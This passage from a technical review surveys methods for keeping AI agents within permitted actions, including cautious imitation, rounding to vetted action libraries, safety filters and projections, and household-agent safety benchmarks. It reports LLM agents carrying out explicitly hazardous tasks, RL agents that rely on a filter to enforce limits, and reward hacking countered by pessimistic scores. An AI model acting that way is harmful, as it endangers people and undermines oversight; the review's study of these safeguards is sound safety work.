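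If the true model of the human is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. Writing ν for the cautious imitator and μ for the human,

$$\nu(a) \le \mu(a) \;\text{ for every } a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu).$$

Any policy within a given limit of the imitator is therefore also within that limit of the human. If the human would never take an action, a policy with a finite divergence from the human never takes it either. Designers can raise the probability that the true model stays in the set as high as they want by including less plausible models, but this leads to more requests for help. Those requests become rare over time, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over an unlimited run.

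This answers the theorem about new events, since the imitator rules out a sudden switch if even one plausible model does. But computing this imitator exactly is impossible in practice, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues had no workable approximation to test. They suggest that a group of differently trained models might be a start, but hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same thing. The imitator also doesn't prevent harmful actions that people do take, including those they approved by mistake.

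Later work has mostly applied caution to the score instead of the imitator. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the score not to overrate unfamiliar answers from a language model. The KL penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary score, but with the pessimistic score the model did better without the penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to picking the best of several candidates, and proves that it beats ordinary selection in a deliberately simplified setting. Both approaches could help with the warehouse library if the mistaken entries were unlike the examples used to train the score. They would help less with the room of fish if switching off that room's cooling had been routine when it held tins.

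*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the KL penalty also limits how much a system can learn. It instead steers training towards policies whose score changes little when the policy changes slightly, because the score tends to be more accurate for those policies. This removes the explicit limit on unusual actions and relies on the score being reliable for whatever policies training produces.

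*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead requires the new policy to be no more likely than a trusted policy to exceed any given level of harm. This is stricter than a quantilizer's bound, which lets each of these probabilities grow by a factor of 1/*q*. In tests on language models, the method made answers less harmful than methods that limit only average harm, while keeping them about as helpful. But unlike the quantilizer's bound, it requires a measure of harm.

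## Experiments on rounding to the nearest entry of a finite library

Most experiments on rounding to a finite list did not study safety. Some researchers wanted an agent to choose quickly from a list too long to search, and others wanted a simulator to carry out what a language model had written. Nobody had vetted the entries for harm, so these experiments mainly show when rounding preserves performance.

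### The Wolpertinger agent

In 2009, Hado van Hasselt and Marco Wiering trained an agent that rounded a learned number to the nearest permitted action, but it had at most 21 actions to choose from. Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, scaled the idea up to a million. Their agent, called Wolpertinger, treats every permitted action as a point in space. For a motor, the coordinates might be forces. At each step, the agent works as follows:

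1. An actor, which is a neural network, turns the current state into a proposal. This is a point in the same space and usually matches no permitted action.
2. A search finds the *k* permitted actions closest to the proposal in straight-line distance.
3. A critic estimates the long-run reward of each of these actions, and the agent executes the one with the highest estimate.

With *k* = 1, only one candidate remains, so the agent rounds the proposal to the nearest action. If *k* is the length of the whole list, the proposal makes no difference, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, as it could with action masking.

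Plain rounding was enough for cart-pole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart back and forth to swing up a pole and keep it balanced. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues divided the range of possible forces into a million values, and the agent learned a good policy with *k* = 1. The nearest permitted force differed from each proposal by at most about a two-millionth of the range, and neighboring forces have almost the same effect, so the covering-radius bound on the loss is tiny. Comparing 5,000 neighbors at each step slowed training from 18 steps per second to 0.6, and the agent did not learn the task in the time available.

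Plain rounding also worked in a grid world where each action was a plan of 20 moves, each either right or down. There are 1,048,576 such plans, and the agent found a nearly optimal policy with *k* = 1. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues explain that many of the plans were equally good, so it hardly mattered which of them the search returned.

With *k* = 1, the agent failed to learn a task with a much shorter list of items. The task was a simulation built from the data of a real recommendation service. At each step, the agent suggested one of 13,138 items, and the user either accepted the suggestion or picked an item at random. The user was twice as likely to leave after ignoring a suggestion. When the agent compared 5% or 10% of the items, it did about as well as when it compared all of them.

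The difference came from how much value varied among neighboring items. Some items were good suggestions in many situations, but in some situations the right item was one that was rarely useful elsewhere. An actor could therefore learn roughly where the right item was and still end up with a poor one next to it. Using a faster search that often missed the true nearest neighbors also noticeably reduced performance on this task.

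Even in the successful runs, the agent tried new items during training by drawing them from a subset of good ones that the simulator supplied. Without this subset, performance on the larger recommendation tasks was typically half as good.

### Why a few extra neighbors help

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues use a simple model to show why comparing a few neighbors helps so much. Let *Q* be the value of the proposal. Each neighbor has a probability *p* of being a bad action, worth only *Q* − *c*. Otherwise, its value is equally likely to be anywhere between *Q* − *b* and *Q* + *b*, where *b* is at most *c*. Their Lemma 1 gives the expected value of the best of *k* neighbors:

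$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } k] = Q + b - p^k(c - b) - \frac{2b}{k+1}\cdot\frac{1 - p^{k+1}}{1 - p}.$$

To prove the formula, we rescale the values so that ordinary neighbors lie between 0 and 1. A neighbor is then worth less than *x* with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*x*. If the neighbors are independent, all *k* are worth less than *x* with that probability raised to the power *k*. This gives the distribution of the best value, and the formula is the mean of that distribution, converted back to the original scale.

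Suppose the proposal is worth 10, ordinary neighbors are worth between 8 and 12, and one neighbor in five is worth nothing. Then *Q* = 10, *b* = 2, *c* = 10 and *p* = 0.2.

| Neighbors compared | Chance that all are bad | Expected value of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8.00 |
| 2 | 4% | 10.03 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.69 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 11.16 |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 11.55 |
| 100 | practically zero | 11.95 |

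Going from one neighbor to three adds 2.69, while the next 97 add only 1.26 in total. The first few help most because the chance that every neighbor is bad falls exponentially with the number of neighbors, *k*. After that, the agent is only choosing among ordinary actions, and the gap to the maximum of 12 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(*k* + 1).

The lemma assumes that bad actions are scattered at random and that the critic's estimates are right. If bad actions cluster, the neighbors of a bad action are probably bad too, and a larger *k* helps less.

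The second assumption is the important one for safety. A "bad" action in the lemma has a low reward, so a good critic will score it low. Suppose instead that 1% of the entries are harmful and that the critic, which ignores harm, scores them highest. The agent then executes a harmful entry whenever at least one of the *k* neighbors is harmful. If harmful entries are scattered at random, this happens 1% of the time with one neighbor, 9.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Adding neighbors to recover performance therefore also raises the risk of executing a harmful entry when the critic is flawed in this way.

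Saving time may not be a good reason to round when the library is small. In a version of the recommendation task with 835 items, scoring every item took only twice as long as scoring 83. A designer with a vetted library of that size could have the critic score every entry, though errors in its scores could then lead to any entry in the library being chosen.

### Lists too long to store

Wolpertinger needs a stored table of all permitted actions, which is impossible when an action combines many settings. In *Dynamic Neighborhood Construction for Structured Large Discrete Action Spaces*, Akkerman, Luy and colleagues (2023) instead generate neighbors as the agent needs them. Their program rounds the proposal and then changes one setting at a time. If each of ten settings can go up or down by one, this produces 20 neighbors, whereas allowing any number of settings to change at once would produce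 59,048. The program moves to a neighbor that the critic rates higher, or sometimes to a worse one to avoid getting stuck, and repeats. The method handled up to 10⁷³ actions, but it relies on evenly spaced settings, such as the number of units to order.

The sampling method of Hoppe and colleagues draws a value for each setting separately, favoring values close to the proposal, so a candidate can differ from the proposal in several settings at once. The table compares this method with plain rounding and the one-setting-at-a-time method. Scores are medians over ten training runs, taken at their peak, and higher is better.

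| Task | Permitted actions | Plain rounding | One setting at a time | Sampled neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, directions in order | 2 × 10¹² | −0.05 | 9.69 | 9.63 |
| Maze, directions shuffled | 2 × 10¹² | 0.39 | 5.59 | 9.29 |
| Ordering stock | 3 × 10³⁶ | −350,824 | −362,376 | −328,336 |
| Recommending one of 343 films | 343 | 1,254 | 1,524 | 2,007 |
| Recommending ten of 343 films | 2 × 10²⁵ | 733 | 784 | 1,942 |

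In the maze, the agent picks ten directions from a numbered list and moves by their combined effect. In the shuffled version, neighboring numbers no longer stand for similar directions. The 66% gain that Hoppe and colleagues report in their abstract comes from this version. The gain was 147% when the agent had to recommend ten films, but only 9% on the stock task, which has the longest list. There was no gain in the ordered maze.

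The largest gains were on tasks with an irregular structure, where the guarantee from Hoppe and colleagues does not apply, so a designer with an irregular library would have to test the method on that library.

Wolpertinger compared 50 neighbors on the task with 343 films and scored only 445, far below plain rounding. This seems to contradict the 2015 results, but the two agents also used different training methods, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the extra neighbors. A test in the ordered maze kept the training method used with plain rounding and changed only how the agent chose an action. Choosing among sampled neighbors raised the peak score from about zero to 8.73, although performance later collapsed.

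In the stock task, the program sampled 40 candidates from a neighborhood of up to 10¹⁹ actions. Hoppe and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample is very unlikely to contain any particular action. Training therefore has to bring the proposal close to a good action first, and sampling then makes small corrections.

The method is awkward for a library of approved actions because it assumes that every combination of settings is permitted, which may not be true of the library, and because it depends on the list of actions staying as it was during training. In a small ordered maze, an agent that normally scored 9.58 never reached the goal after the researchers shuffled the directions. Adding two directions lowered its score to 8.28, and adding four made it fail. In the shuffled maze, adding two made it fail. If people keep revising a library, they may have to retrain the optimizer, or at least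 retest it, after each revision.

### Household plans matched to permitted steps

Huang and colleagues tested their program, which rounds a language model's phrases to steps that VirtualHome accepts, on 88 chores in seven simulated homes. A plan counted as executable if the simulator recognized every step and each step was possible at that point. For example, the character must open the fridge before taking out the milk. Ten people also judged whether each plan would complete the chore.

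With GPT-3, the largest model tested, the share of executable plans rose from 7.79% to 73.05%, while the share that people judged correct fell from 77.86% to 66.13%. The fall is only slightly larger than its statistical uncertainty, but Codex, a model trained to write computer code, showed a similar one. Plans that people wrote with the simulator's limited set of actions were correct about 70% of the time, so that limited set may account for part of the loss.

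Huang and colleagues found that, apart from instructions that combined several steps, the main source of error was plans that ended too early. VirtualHome lacks some of the actions and objects the chores require, so the program sometimes found no step similar enough to continue.

The program ends a plan if the best match scores below a threshold, or if more than half of the model's suggestions for the next step are empty. The threshold prevents the program from substituting an unrelated step, but stopping also loses the later steps. In a real kitchen, stopping just after "switch on stove" could be more dangerous than never starting.

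The timing of the matching made a large difference. Suppose a model writes "get the milk out of the fridge", and the closest permitted step is "open fridge". If the model has already written the whole plan, its next step may be to pour milk that is still in the fridge. If the program replaces the step first, the model continues from "open fridge" and can write "grab milk" next.

| Procedure | Executable plans, GPT-3 | Executable plans, Codex |
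|---|---|---|
| No matching, fixed example in the prompt | 7.8% | 18.1% |
| No matching, example of a similar chore | 36.0% | 31.5% |
| Similar example, matching after the whole plan | 40.1% | 55.2% |
| Similar example, matching each step before the next | 73.1% | 78.6% |

For GPT-3, a better example in the prompt accounted for 28 points of the improvement. Rounding the finished plan added only 4, and rounding each step in turn added another 33. Most of the benefit of rounding therefore came from giving the optimizer each rounded action before it planned the next step.

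The distance measure also affected how many plans were executable. When the program represented a phrase by averaging the numbers for its individual words, 47% of GPT-3's plans were executable, compared with 68% to 78% when it used one of four models designed to represent whole sentences. About a quarter of the plans still failed with these models, because matching ensures that the simulator recognizes a step but not that the step is possible at that moment.

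### Planners that stay within the permitted steps

GPT-3 and Codex are long out of date, and many later planners don't use a distance. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) describes several alternatives. In SayCan, a robot planner from 2022, a language model scores how well each of the robot's skills suits the task. The program multiplies this score by an estimate of whether the robot can currently carry out the skill. For example, if someone asks the robot to wipe up a spill, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for the task but only 0.1 for feasibility because no sponge is within reach. "Look for a sponge" might score 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge.

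Other systems use a language model to translate the request into a formal planning language such as PDDL, which describes each action by its preconditions (what must be true before it) and its effects (what is true afterwards). An ordinary planning program can then search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) combine such rules with a form of masking. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. Before each token, their program rules out every token that can't lead to an action possible in the current state. While the fridge is closed, the model can write "open fridge" but not "take milk". A search then compares possible continuations by how close they come to the goal.

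They used models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The planner completed between 94.5% and 99.5% of tasks in VirtualHome and between 90.3% and 97.8% in ALFWorld, another household simulator. Gemini-3-Flash, a larger commercial model that chose each action directly from images, managed 91.0% and 50.8%. Tests with the 27-billion-parameter model show what each part contributed:

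| Planning method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mask nor search | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Mask only | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search only | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Mask and search | 99.0% | 95.5% |

With the mask alone, every step the model wrote in ALFWorld was possible under the rules, but most plans still failed to reach the goal. Restricting actions can guarantee that a plan runs without making it a good plan, which was also the problem with the matched plans from GPT-3.

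These success rates are not directly comparable with the 66% of GPT-3's matched plans that people judged correct. Albinhassan and colleagues used four families of VirtualHome tasks with precisely defined goals, such as putting certain objects in the dishwasher, while the earlier chores were open-ended. Their planner also started with a complete set of rules for what each action requires and does. Most of its remaining failures came from missing or misidentifying an object, such as a fork that blended into a tabletop.

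*CausGround* (2026) describes a planner that learns such rules from experience. It tries an action under different conditions and keeps the conditions that distinguish success from failure. For instance, it might learn that placing something in the fridge works only when the door is open. The language model receives the relevant rules along with the task and an image of the scene. This raised average success in an image-based version of VirtualHome from 24.9% to 53.3%, and for one model, success on long tasks rose from 12% to 44%.

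Masking individual tokens requires access to the model while it generates text, but rounding does not, so designers can still use rounding with models available only through a company's interface.

### Permitted steps and harmful plans

None of these results measures harm. A plan to heat soup in a metal bowl could count as executable in a simulator that has no rule against putting metal in the microwave. The person judging whether the plan completes the chore might not notice the problem. Rounding can also hide the danger by turning "microwave the potato in its foil" into "put potato in microwave", which no longer mentions the foil even though the potato is still wrapped in it.

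Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSafe*, measured success and safety separately for plans made from a fixed set of household actions. Their 243 test cases averaged 12 potential hazards each, such as a metal spoon left in the microwave or an expired potato. Every task had at least one safe solution. A checker looked for hazards before each action and at the end of the plan.

Without safety instructions, Gemini-3-pro completed 93.4% of the tasks, but only 35.8% without triggering a hazard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 82.3%, but only 25.9% without triggering a hazard. Some hazards were minor, such as leaving a cabinet open, so these figures don't measure how many plans would have injured someone. Still, even when a model uses only permitted actions, a high success rate is little evidence that its plans are safe.

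The models completed more tasks safely when Farag and colleagues gave them written guidelines and examples of safe plans, and asked them to check their own plans for hazards. Gemini-3-pro then completed 78.2% of the tasks safely, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 63.8%. Gemini's overall success rate fell only slightly, to 90.1%. The list of permitted actions stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from how the models used it.

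In a separate test, Gemini-3-pro identified 99.2% of unsafe actions when it saw one action and a description of the surroundings. But it often failed to avoid such actions when it had to write a whole plan.

A list of permitted actions also does not protect against harmful requests. SafeAgentBench, a test published in 2024, gives agents 17 high-level actions and asks them to do things like put bread on the stove and turn the stove on. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), even the most cautious agent refused only 10% of the explicitly hazardous tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents carried out detailed hazardous tasks at rates of up to 69%.

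*AGENTSAFE* (2025) is closer to a rounding scheme, because it translates an agent's free-text plan into basic actions that a simulator can execute. The agents in its tests often failed to reject hazardous commands. A good translator makes plans for such commands easier to carry out, because it removes wording errors that would otherwise stop them.

The rules behind *CAPSafe* could be used to restrict harm directly. Farag and colleagues define 41 causes of hazards, each by an action, the kinds of object involved and the properties that make the action dangerous. One rule covers wiping a stove burner while it is hot. Albinhassan and colleagues' planner could treat these rules as extra preconditions, so that a hot burner would rule out wiping it just as a closed fridge rules out taking the milk. Requirements such as switching off the stove afterwards could become part of the goal. Neither group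 tested this combination, and it would cover only the hazards that someone had written down.

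## Experiments on training an agent behind a projection

Rounding GPT-3's household plans to permitted steps could not change how it made proposals, because its training was already over. A reinforcement-learning agent can train with a projection in place, so that its proposals adapt to the corrections. It may learn to propose permitted actions, or to rely on the projection to correct whatever it proposes.

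Most experiments on this question used continuous actions and safe sets that engineers had calculated, not libraries that people had vetted.

### Two places to put the projection

Markgraf and colleagues compare two arrangements, each with an actor that proposes actions and a critic that rates them. In the environment arrangement, the learning algorithm treats the projection as part of the outside world. If the actor proposes 6 m/s and the vehicle moves at 2 m/s, the algorithm records 6 m/s with the resulting reward, so the critic estimates the value of proposals. In the policy arrangement, the projection is the last layer of the actor's network. The algorithm records 2 m/s, and the critic estimates the value of executed actions only.

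Training adjusts the actor's parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected total reward *J*. For an actor that always makes the same proposal in the same state, the chain rule gives this direction. Write *p* for the proposal, Φ for the projection and *a* = Φ(*s*, *p*) for the executed action. In the environment arrangement,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi(s)\; \nabla_p Q(s,p)\big],$$

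and in the policy arrangement,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi(s)\; \nabla_p \Phi(s,p)\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big].$$

The extra factor, ∇Φ, is the rate at which the executed action changes when the proposal changes. Including it should help because it gives the training algorithm exact information about the projection, which the algorithm has to learn from experience in the other arrangement. But part of this factor is zero for unsafe proposals.

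### Action aliasing

The vehicle that is 5 m from a wall may approach it at no more than 2 m/s. If each proposal is written as a pair, with the speed toward the wall first and the speed along it second, then (3, 3), (6, 3) and (60, 3) all become (2, 3). These proposals lie on a straight line that meets the edge of the safe set at a right angle. Projection sends every unsafe proposal on that line to the same point, an effect called action aliasing.

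Suppose the best action is (1, 3) and the actor proposes (6, 3). The vehicle moves at (2, 3), and a lower speed toward the wall would be better. In the policy arrangement, the derivative of the projection is

$$\nabla_p \Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

because changing the 6 to 5.9 or 6.1 makes no difference to the executed action. The critic may estimate correctly that slowing down would help, but multiplying by the zero removes that information. Training can still adjust the speed along the wall, while the actor goes on proposing 6 m/s toward it. If there is also a limit of 3 m/s along the wall and the actor proposes (6, 5), the executed action is the corner (2, 3). All four numbers in the derivative are then zero, and that state gives no training signal at all.

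The environment arrangement doesn't use this derivative, but its critic has the same problem. Approach speeds of 3, 6 and 60 m/s all earn the same reward, so a perfect critic gives them the same value, and the slope that should guide the actor's choice of speed is again zero. Real critics are imperfect, and their errors may leave some slope that leads the actor back to the safe set. In the policy arrangement, the projection itself produces the zero, so errors in the critic can't remove it. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more damage there.

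A different mapping can avoid the problem. Walter and colleagues study the ray mask, which moves every proposal towards the center of the safe set instead of moving only the unsafe ones to its edge. Suppose an agent can steer up to 10 degrees either way and only angles up to 2 degrees are safe. The simplest ray mask divides every angle by five, so 10 becomes 2 and 5 becomes 1. Different proposals stay different, but the mask also changes safe ones, turning 2 degrees into 0.4. A curved version maps 10 to 2, 5 to 1.97 and 2 to 1.52. It changes safe proposals less, but large angles land so close together that little training signal remains.

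Rounding to a finite library causes aliasing for all proposals, including safe ones. With entries at 0, 30 and 50 km/h, proposals of 42, 48 and 55 all become 50. The derivative is zero except at the jumps between entries, where it doesn't exist. The policy arrangement therefore can't work with plain rounding unless the designer replaces the derivative with something else. An agent in the environment arrangement can still learn by varying its proposals at random, since some will round to a different entry.

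### Why the best possible result is the same

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements have the same optimal value. In both, the actor makes a proposal based on the state, the projection turns the proposal into an action, and the action leads to a reward and a new state. The arrangements differ only in whether the projection counts as part of the agent or part of the world, so an actor with the same parameters behaves identically and earns the same expected reward in both.

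No agent in the policy arrangement can earn more than the best agent in the environment arrangement. Projection leaves safe actions unchanged, so an agent in the environment arrangement could propose the actions that any agent in the policy arrangement executes, and it would earn the same reward.

The argument holds if the projection always gives the same output for a given input and leaves permitted actions unchanged. Rounding to a library with a fixed tie-breaking rule meets both conditions, so the result applies there too. The choice of arrangement affects only whether training finds the best policy.

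The choice between the two arrangements makes no difference for some algorithms. Markgraf and colleagues prove that A2C, one of the two algorithms in the experiments, makes the same updates in both if it starts from the same parameters. A2C's actor assigns probabilities to proposals and draws one at random. Its critic estimates the value of states, not actions, and training raises the probability of proposals that turned out better than expected. None of these steps uses the derivative of the projection.

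### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested A2C and TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic actor, on four simulated tasks:

- holding a pendulum upright
- keeping a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers, at a fixed point
- steering a small robot to a goal past three obstacles, at least one of which stands in the way
- running a home's battery and heat pump cheaply while keeping the rooms between 18 and 24 °C

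They trained seven agents for each setting and tested each agent ten times with the projection active.

They also tried three ways of discouraging corrections, all based on the squared distance between proposal and executed action,

$$h = w\,\|p - a\|^2,$$

where the weight *w* was 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2. In the environment arrangement, they subtracted *h* from the reward. This makes aliased proposals distinguishable again. With *w* = 1, an approach speed of 3 m/s costs 1 and a speed of 6 m/s costs 16, although the vehicle moves at 2 m/s in both cases.

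Subtracting *h* from the reward would not be enough in the policy arrangement, because the derivative of the projection would still contain zeros. One remedy is to add *h* directly to the quantity that training minimizes. This moves unsafe proposals towards the edge of the safe set, but the effect fades as the proposals get closer, so they may never reach a better action inside it. It also doesn't account for corrections at later steps. Markgraf and colleagues therefore introduced a penalty critic, a second critic that estimates the sum of future penalties for each proposal.

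The table shows average returns for TD3. A return is the total reward in a test run, and values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Environment, no penalty | Environment, best penalty | Policy, no penalty | Policy, best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Robot with obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Home energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

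Without a penalty, the policy arrangement did slightly better on the pendulum and much worse on the other three tasks, where several training runs never settled on a good policy. The remedies largely fixed this. On every task, at least one of them matched or beat the environment arrangement with its best penalty, within statistical uncertainty.

The comparison somewhat favors the remedies, because each figure in the last column is the best of eight results (two remedies with four weights each), while each figure for the environment arrangement is the best of four. Results also varied widely between runs.

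The penalty critic gave the best result in the policy arrangement on the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks. Adding *h* directly was better for the robot with obstacles. The robot's shortest safe path runs close to the obstacles, so the best action usually lies on the edge of the safe set, and a method that stops at the edge loses little.

Penalties can also do harm, because they change what the agent is trying to achieve. On the pendulum task, TD3 in the environment arrangement needed almost no corrections even without a penalty, and adding one with a weight of 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5. A2C did need a penalty on the pendulum task, where the best weight raised its return from −177 to −25. But on the obstacle task, a weight of 1 lowered the return from −19 to −50 and raised the number of corrections from 57 to 100 per run. Markgraf and colleagues point to how hard it is to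 balance safety against the task when the best path runs close to the obstacles.

The policy arrangement also took longer to train, about 3.6 times as long as the environment arrangement on the obstacle task, 5 to 6 times on the pendulum, and up to 12 times on the other two. The extra time goes into calculating how the solution of the projection problem changes with the proposal. This is harder when the safety check has to confirm that a whole set of possible next states lies inside the safe set than when it only has to check whether one action is permitted. For these reasons, the environment arrangement is a reasonable starting point, especially where a good penalty weight is hard to find.

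### Projection compared with replacement

An earlier benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues compared projection with other ways of restricting an agent. They trained agents on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, with ten runs per setting, using five algorithms: TD3, SAC, DQN, and two versions of PPO, one for continuous actions and one for a finite list of actions. Unlike the restricted agents, the unrestricted ones broke safety limits even after their performance had leveled off. The restricted agents learned about as fast or faster, perhaps because they had fewer actions to explore.

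For action replacement, they replaced each unsafe proposal with a random safe action. They also tested a penalty, this time the same amount for every correction. The table shows their results for trained quadrotor agents with the restriction still active, averaged over the five algorithms. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Method | Average reward | Share of steps corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | −0.24 | 37% |
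| Projection with penalty | −0.21 | 24% |
| Random replacement | −0.18 | 8% |
| Random replacement with penalty | −0.16 | 6% |

Aliasing is a likely reason that a random safe action worked better than the closest one. Under projection, an agent that proposes a dangerous action gets the nearest safe one, which is often quite good, so it has little reason to stop. With random replacement, the agent loses control of what happens next and can usually do better by proposing a safe action. The shortage of safe actions at the edge of the safe set probably hurt projection too.

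The penalty's effect varied by algorithm, which the averages don't show. With projection, the penalty cut the share of corrected steps for the two algorithms that choose from a finite list of actions, from 46% to 2% for that version of PPO and from 12% to zero for DQN. The share hardly changed for the three algorithms with continuous actions: SAC went from 52% to 49%, continuous PPO from 47% to 44%, and TD3 stayed at 26%.

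This fits the geometry. A constant penalty makes all unsafe proposals worse by the same amount, so the critic's estimate stays flat across them and still gives an actor that follows slopes no direction to move in. An algorithm that learns about each entry in a list separately needs no slope, because it only has to learn that some entries are penalized more than others. A penalty proportional to distance supplies the missing slope, and Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which such penalties often beat constant ones. According to them, *Safety filtering while training* (2025), by Federico Pizarro Bejarano and two colleagues, confirmed this with a real quadrotor.

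A distance penalty could mislead an agent that rounds to a library. Suppose the entries are 30 and 50 km/h, the agent proposes 38, and 50 would be the better choice. The penalty pulls the proposal down towards 30, away from 40, where it would start rounding to 50. For a library, it may be better to let the agent choose among the entries directly, or at least to begin training without a penalty so that it tries several.

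Krasowski and colleagues also compared recording the agent's proposal for a corrected step, as in the environment arrangement, with recording the executed action. On the quadrotor task with projection, recording the executed action improved TD3's reward slightly, from −0.25 to −0.21, but lowered continuous PPO's from −0.31 to −0.44. PPO assumes that its data come from its current policy, and corrected actions violate that assumption.

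Projection also sometimes failed in practice, because small numerical errors left the program unable to find any permitted action, so it needed a backup. From their own experience, Krasowski and colleagues would recommend projection only to engineers who already have a suitable barrier function or predictive filter. But both of their tasks involved holding a system steady. They think their results probably carry over to real systems, but call for tests on more complex tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

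### What the agent does once the filter is gone

All of these tests kept the filter on, and neither benchmark includes a test without it. Safe behavior behind a filter is weak evidence that the agent itself is safe, because a good filter makes every agent's behavior safe. Only the log of corrections shows which agents might be dangerous without the filter.

The number of corrections gives a limit on that danger. If an agent completes a run without a single correction, the filter made no difference, and the agent would have behaved in exactly the same way without it. Removing the filter can therefore change only the runs in which it made a correction. If *N* is the number of corrections in a run, then

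$$\Pr(\text{violation without the filter}) \le \Pr(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N].$$

The bound assumes that the filter is reliable and that the agent faces the same kinds of situations as in the tests. It is useful only when corrections are rare. An average of 0.01 corrections per run means that at most about 1% of runs could go wrong without the filter, whereas an average of 4 gives no guarantee.

On the home energy task, Markgraf and colleagues report both returns and corrections for TD3:

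| Agent | Average return | Corrections per run |
|---|---|---|
| Environment arrangement, no penalty | −16.1 | 17.2 |
| Environment arrangement, penalty with weight 1 | −23.1 | 0.0 |
| Policy arrangement, no penalty | −26.5 | 23.0 |
| Policy arrangement, penalty critic with weight 2 | −12.6 | 11.7 |

The projection is designed to keep all four agents within the same limits. The agent with the best return needed about 12 corrections per run, so there is no evidence that it would keep the rooms above 18 °C on its own. The agent with no corrections had a much lower return, but it would have stayed within the limits in every test even without the projection. A designer who looked only at safety and performance with the projection in place would choose the first agent without noticing how often it needed correction.

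No corrections occurred in the 70 test runs, but if the runs were independent, that result would still be compatible with about 4% of runs needing correction.

In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, fewer corrections often coincided with higher rewards. Their tasks rewarded the agent for staying near a resting point that was also safe, so learning the task largely meant learning to be safe. On the energy task, cheap electricity and a comfortable temperature can require different actions, and an agent may earn more reward by relying on the filter to enforce the limits.

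Counting corrections can also exaggerate the danger. A cautious filter rejects some safe proposals, and an agent that is always 0.01 m/s over a limit gets as many corrections as one that is always 10 m/s over. Recording the size of each correction helps distinguish these two agents. But a single missed correction can lead to more trouble than its size suggests, because an agent that has always trained behind a filter has never been in the states the filter blocks and has no experience of getting back from them.

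With a finite library, counting how often the projection changes a proposal is nearly useless, because rounding changes almost every one. A better measure is how often the safety check removes the entry that rounding alone would choose. If the approved speeds are 0, 1, 3 and 6 m/s and the limit is 2 m/s, a proposal of 1.2 rounds to 1 and needs no safety correction, but a proposal of 6 would round to 6, which the check removes. An agent that rarely triggers the check has learned to choose entries that suit the situation.

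Adding a filter only after training can cause the opposite problem. Walter and colleagues warn that an agent trained without a filter may come to depend on unsafe states or actions. If the only route it has learned to a goal crosses a forbidden area, the filter will block that route and the agent will have no other. In their experiments on three control tasks, agents trained with suitable filters did at least as well as agents trained without one.

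### Learning from a trusted policy

An agent can also learn without proposing unsafe actions. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026), a trusted policy collects all the training data. The policy must stay within the safe states and vary its actions enough to show which work better, but it doesn't have to perform well. There is no aliasing because nothing corrects the policy's actions.

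The method first trains a critic and then derives the new policy from it. The critic needs a special rule because it never sees what happens after an unsafe action and might overrate one. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the highest-rated action at the next step. Lim and colleagues replace that maximum with an average weighted by the trusted policy β. The value of the next state *s*′ is

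$$\lambda \ln \sum_{a} \beta(a \mid s')\, e^{Q(s',a)/\lambda},$$

and the final policy chooses actions in proportion to

$$\beta(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

A large λ keeps the agent close to the trusted policy β, while a small λ makes it mostly take the highest-rated action among those β uses. If β gave an action zero probability, the agent would never take that action, just as if the action were missing from a library.

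However, the method mixes a small amount of random choice into β so that no probability is exactly zero. If the trusted policy chooses equally between two of four actions and random choice makes up 10% of the mixture, each of the two unused actions gets 2.5%. When the critic assigns values of 0.9 to the trusted actions and 0 to the others, and λ = 0.5, the final policy takes an untrusted action about 0.9% of the time. In a state where the critic rates all four equally, it does so 5% of the time. The mixture adds no risk during data collection, because the trusted policy collects the data without it. But the mixture is used to train the critic, and the finished agent could take an action that the trusted policy never would.

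Lim and colleagues tested the method on two simple tasks, with five runs per setting. In one, the agent crossed a frozen lake of 16 squares without falling into a hole. It outperformed the trusted policy and learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning from the same policy.

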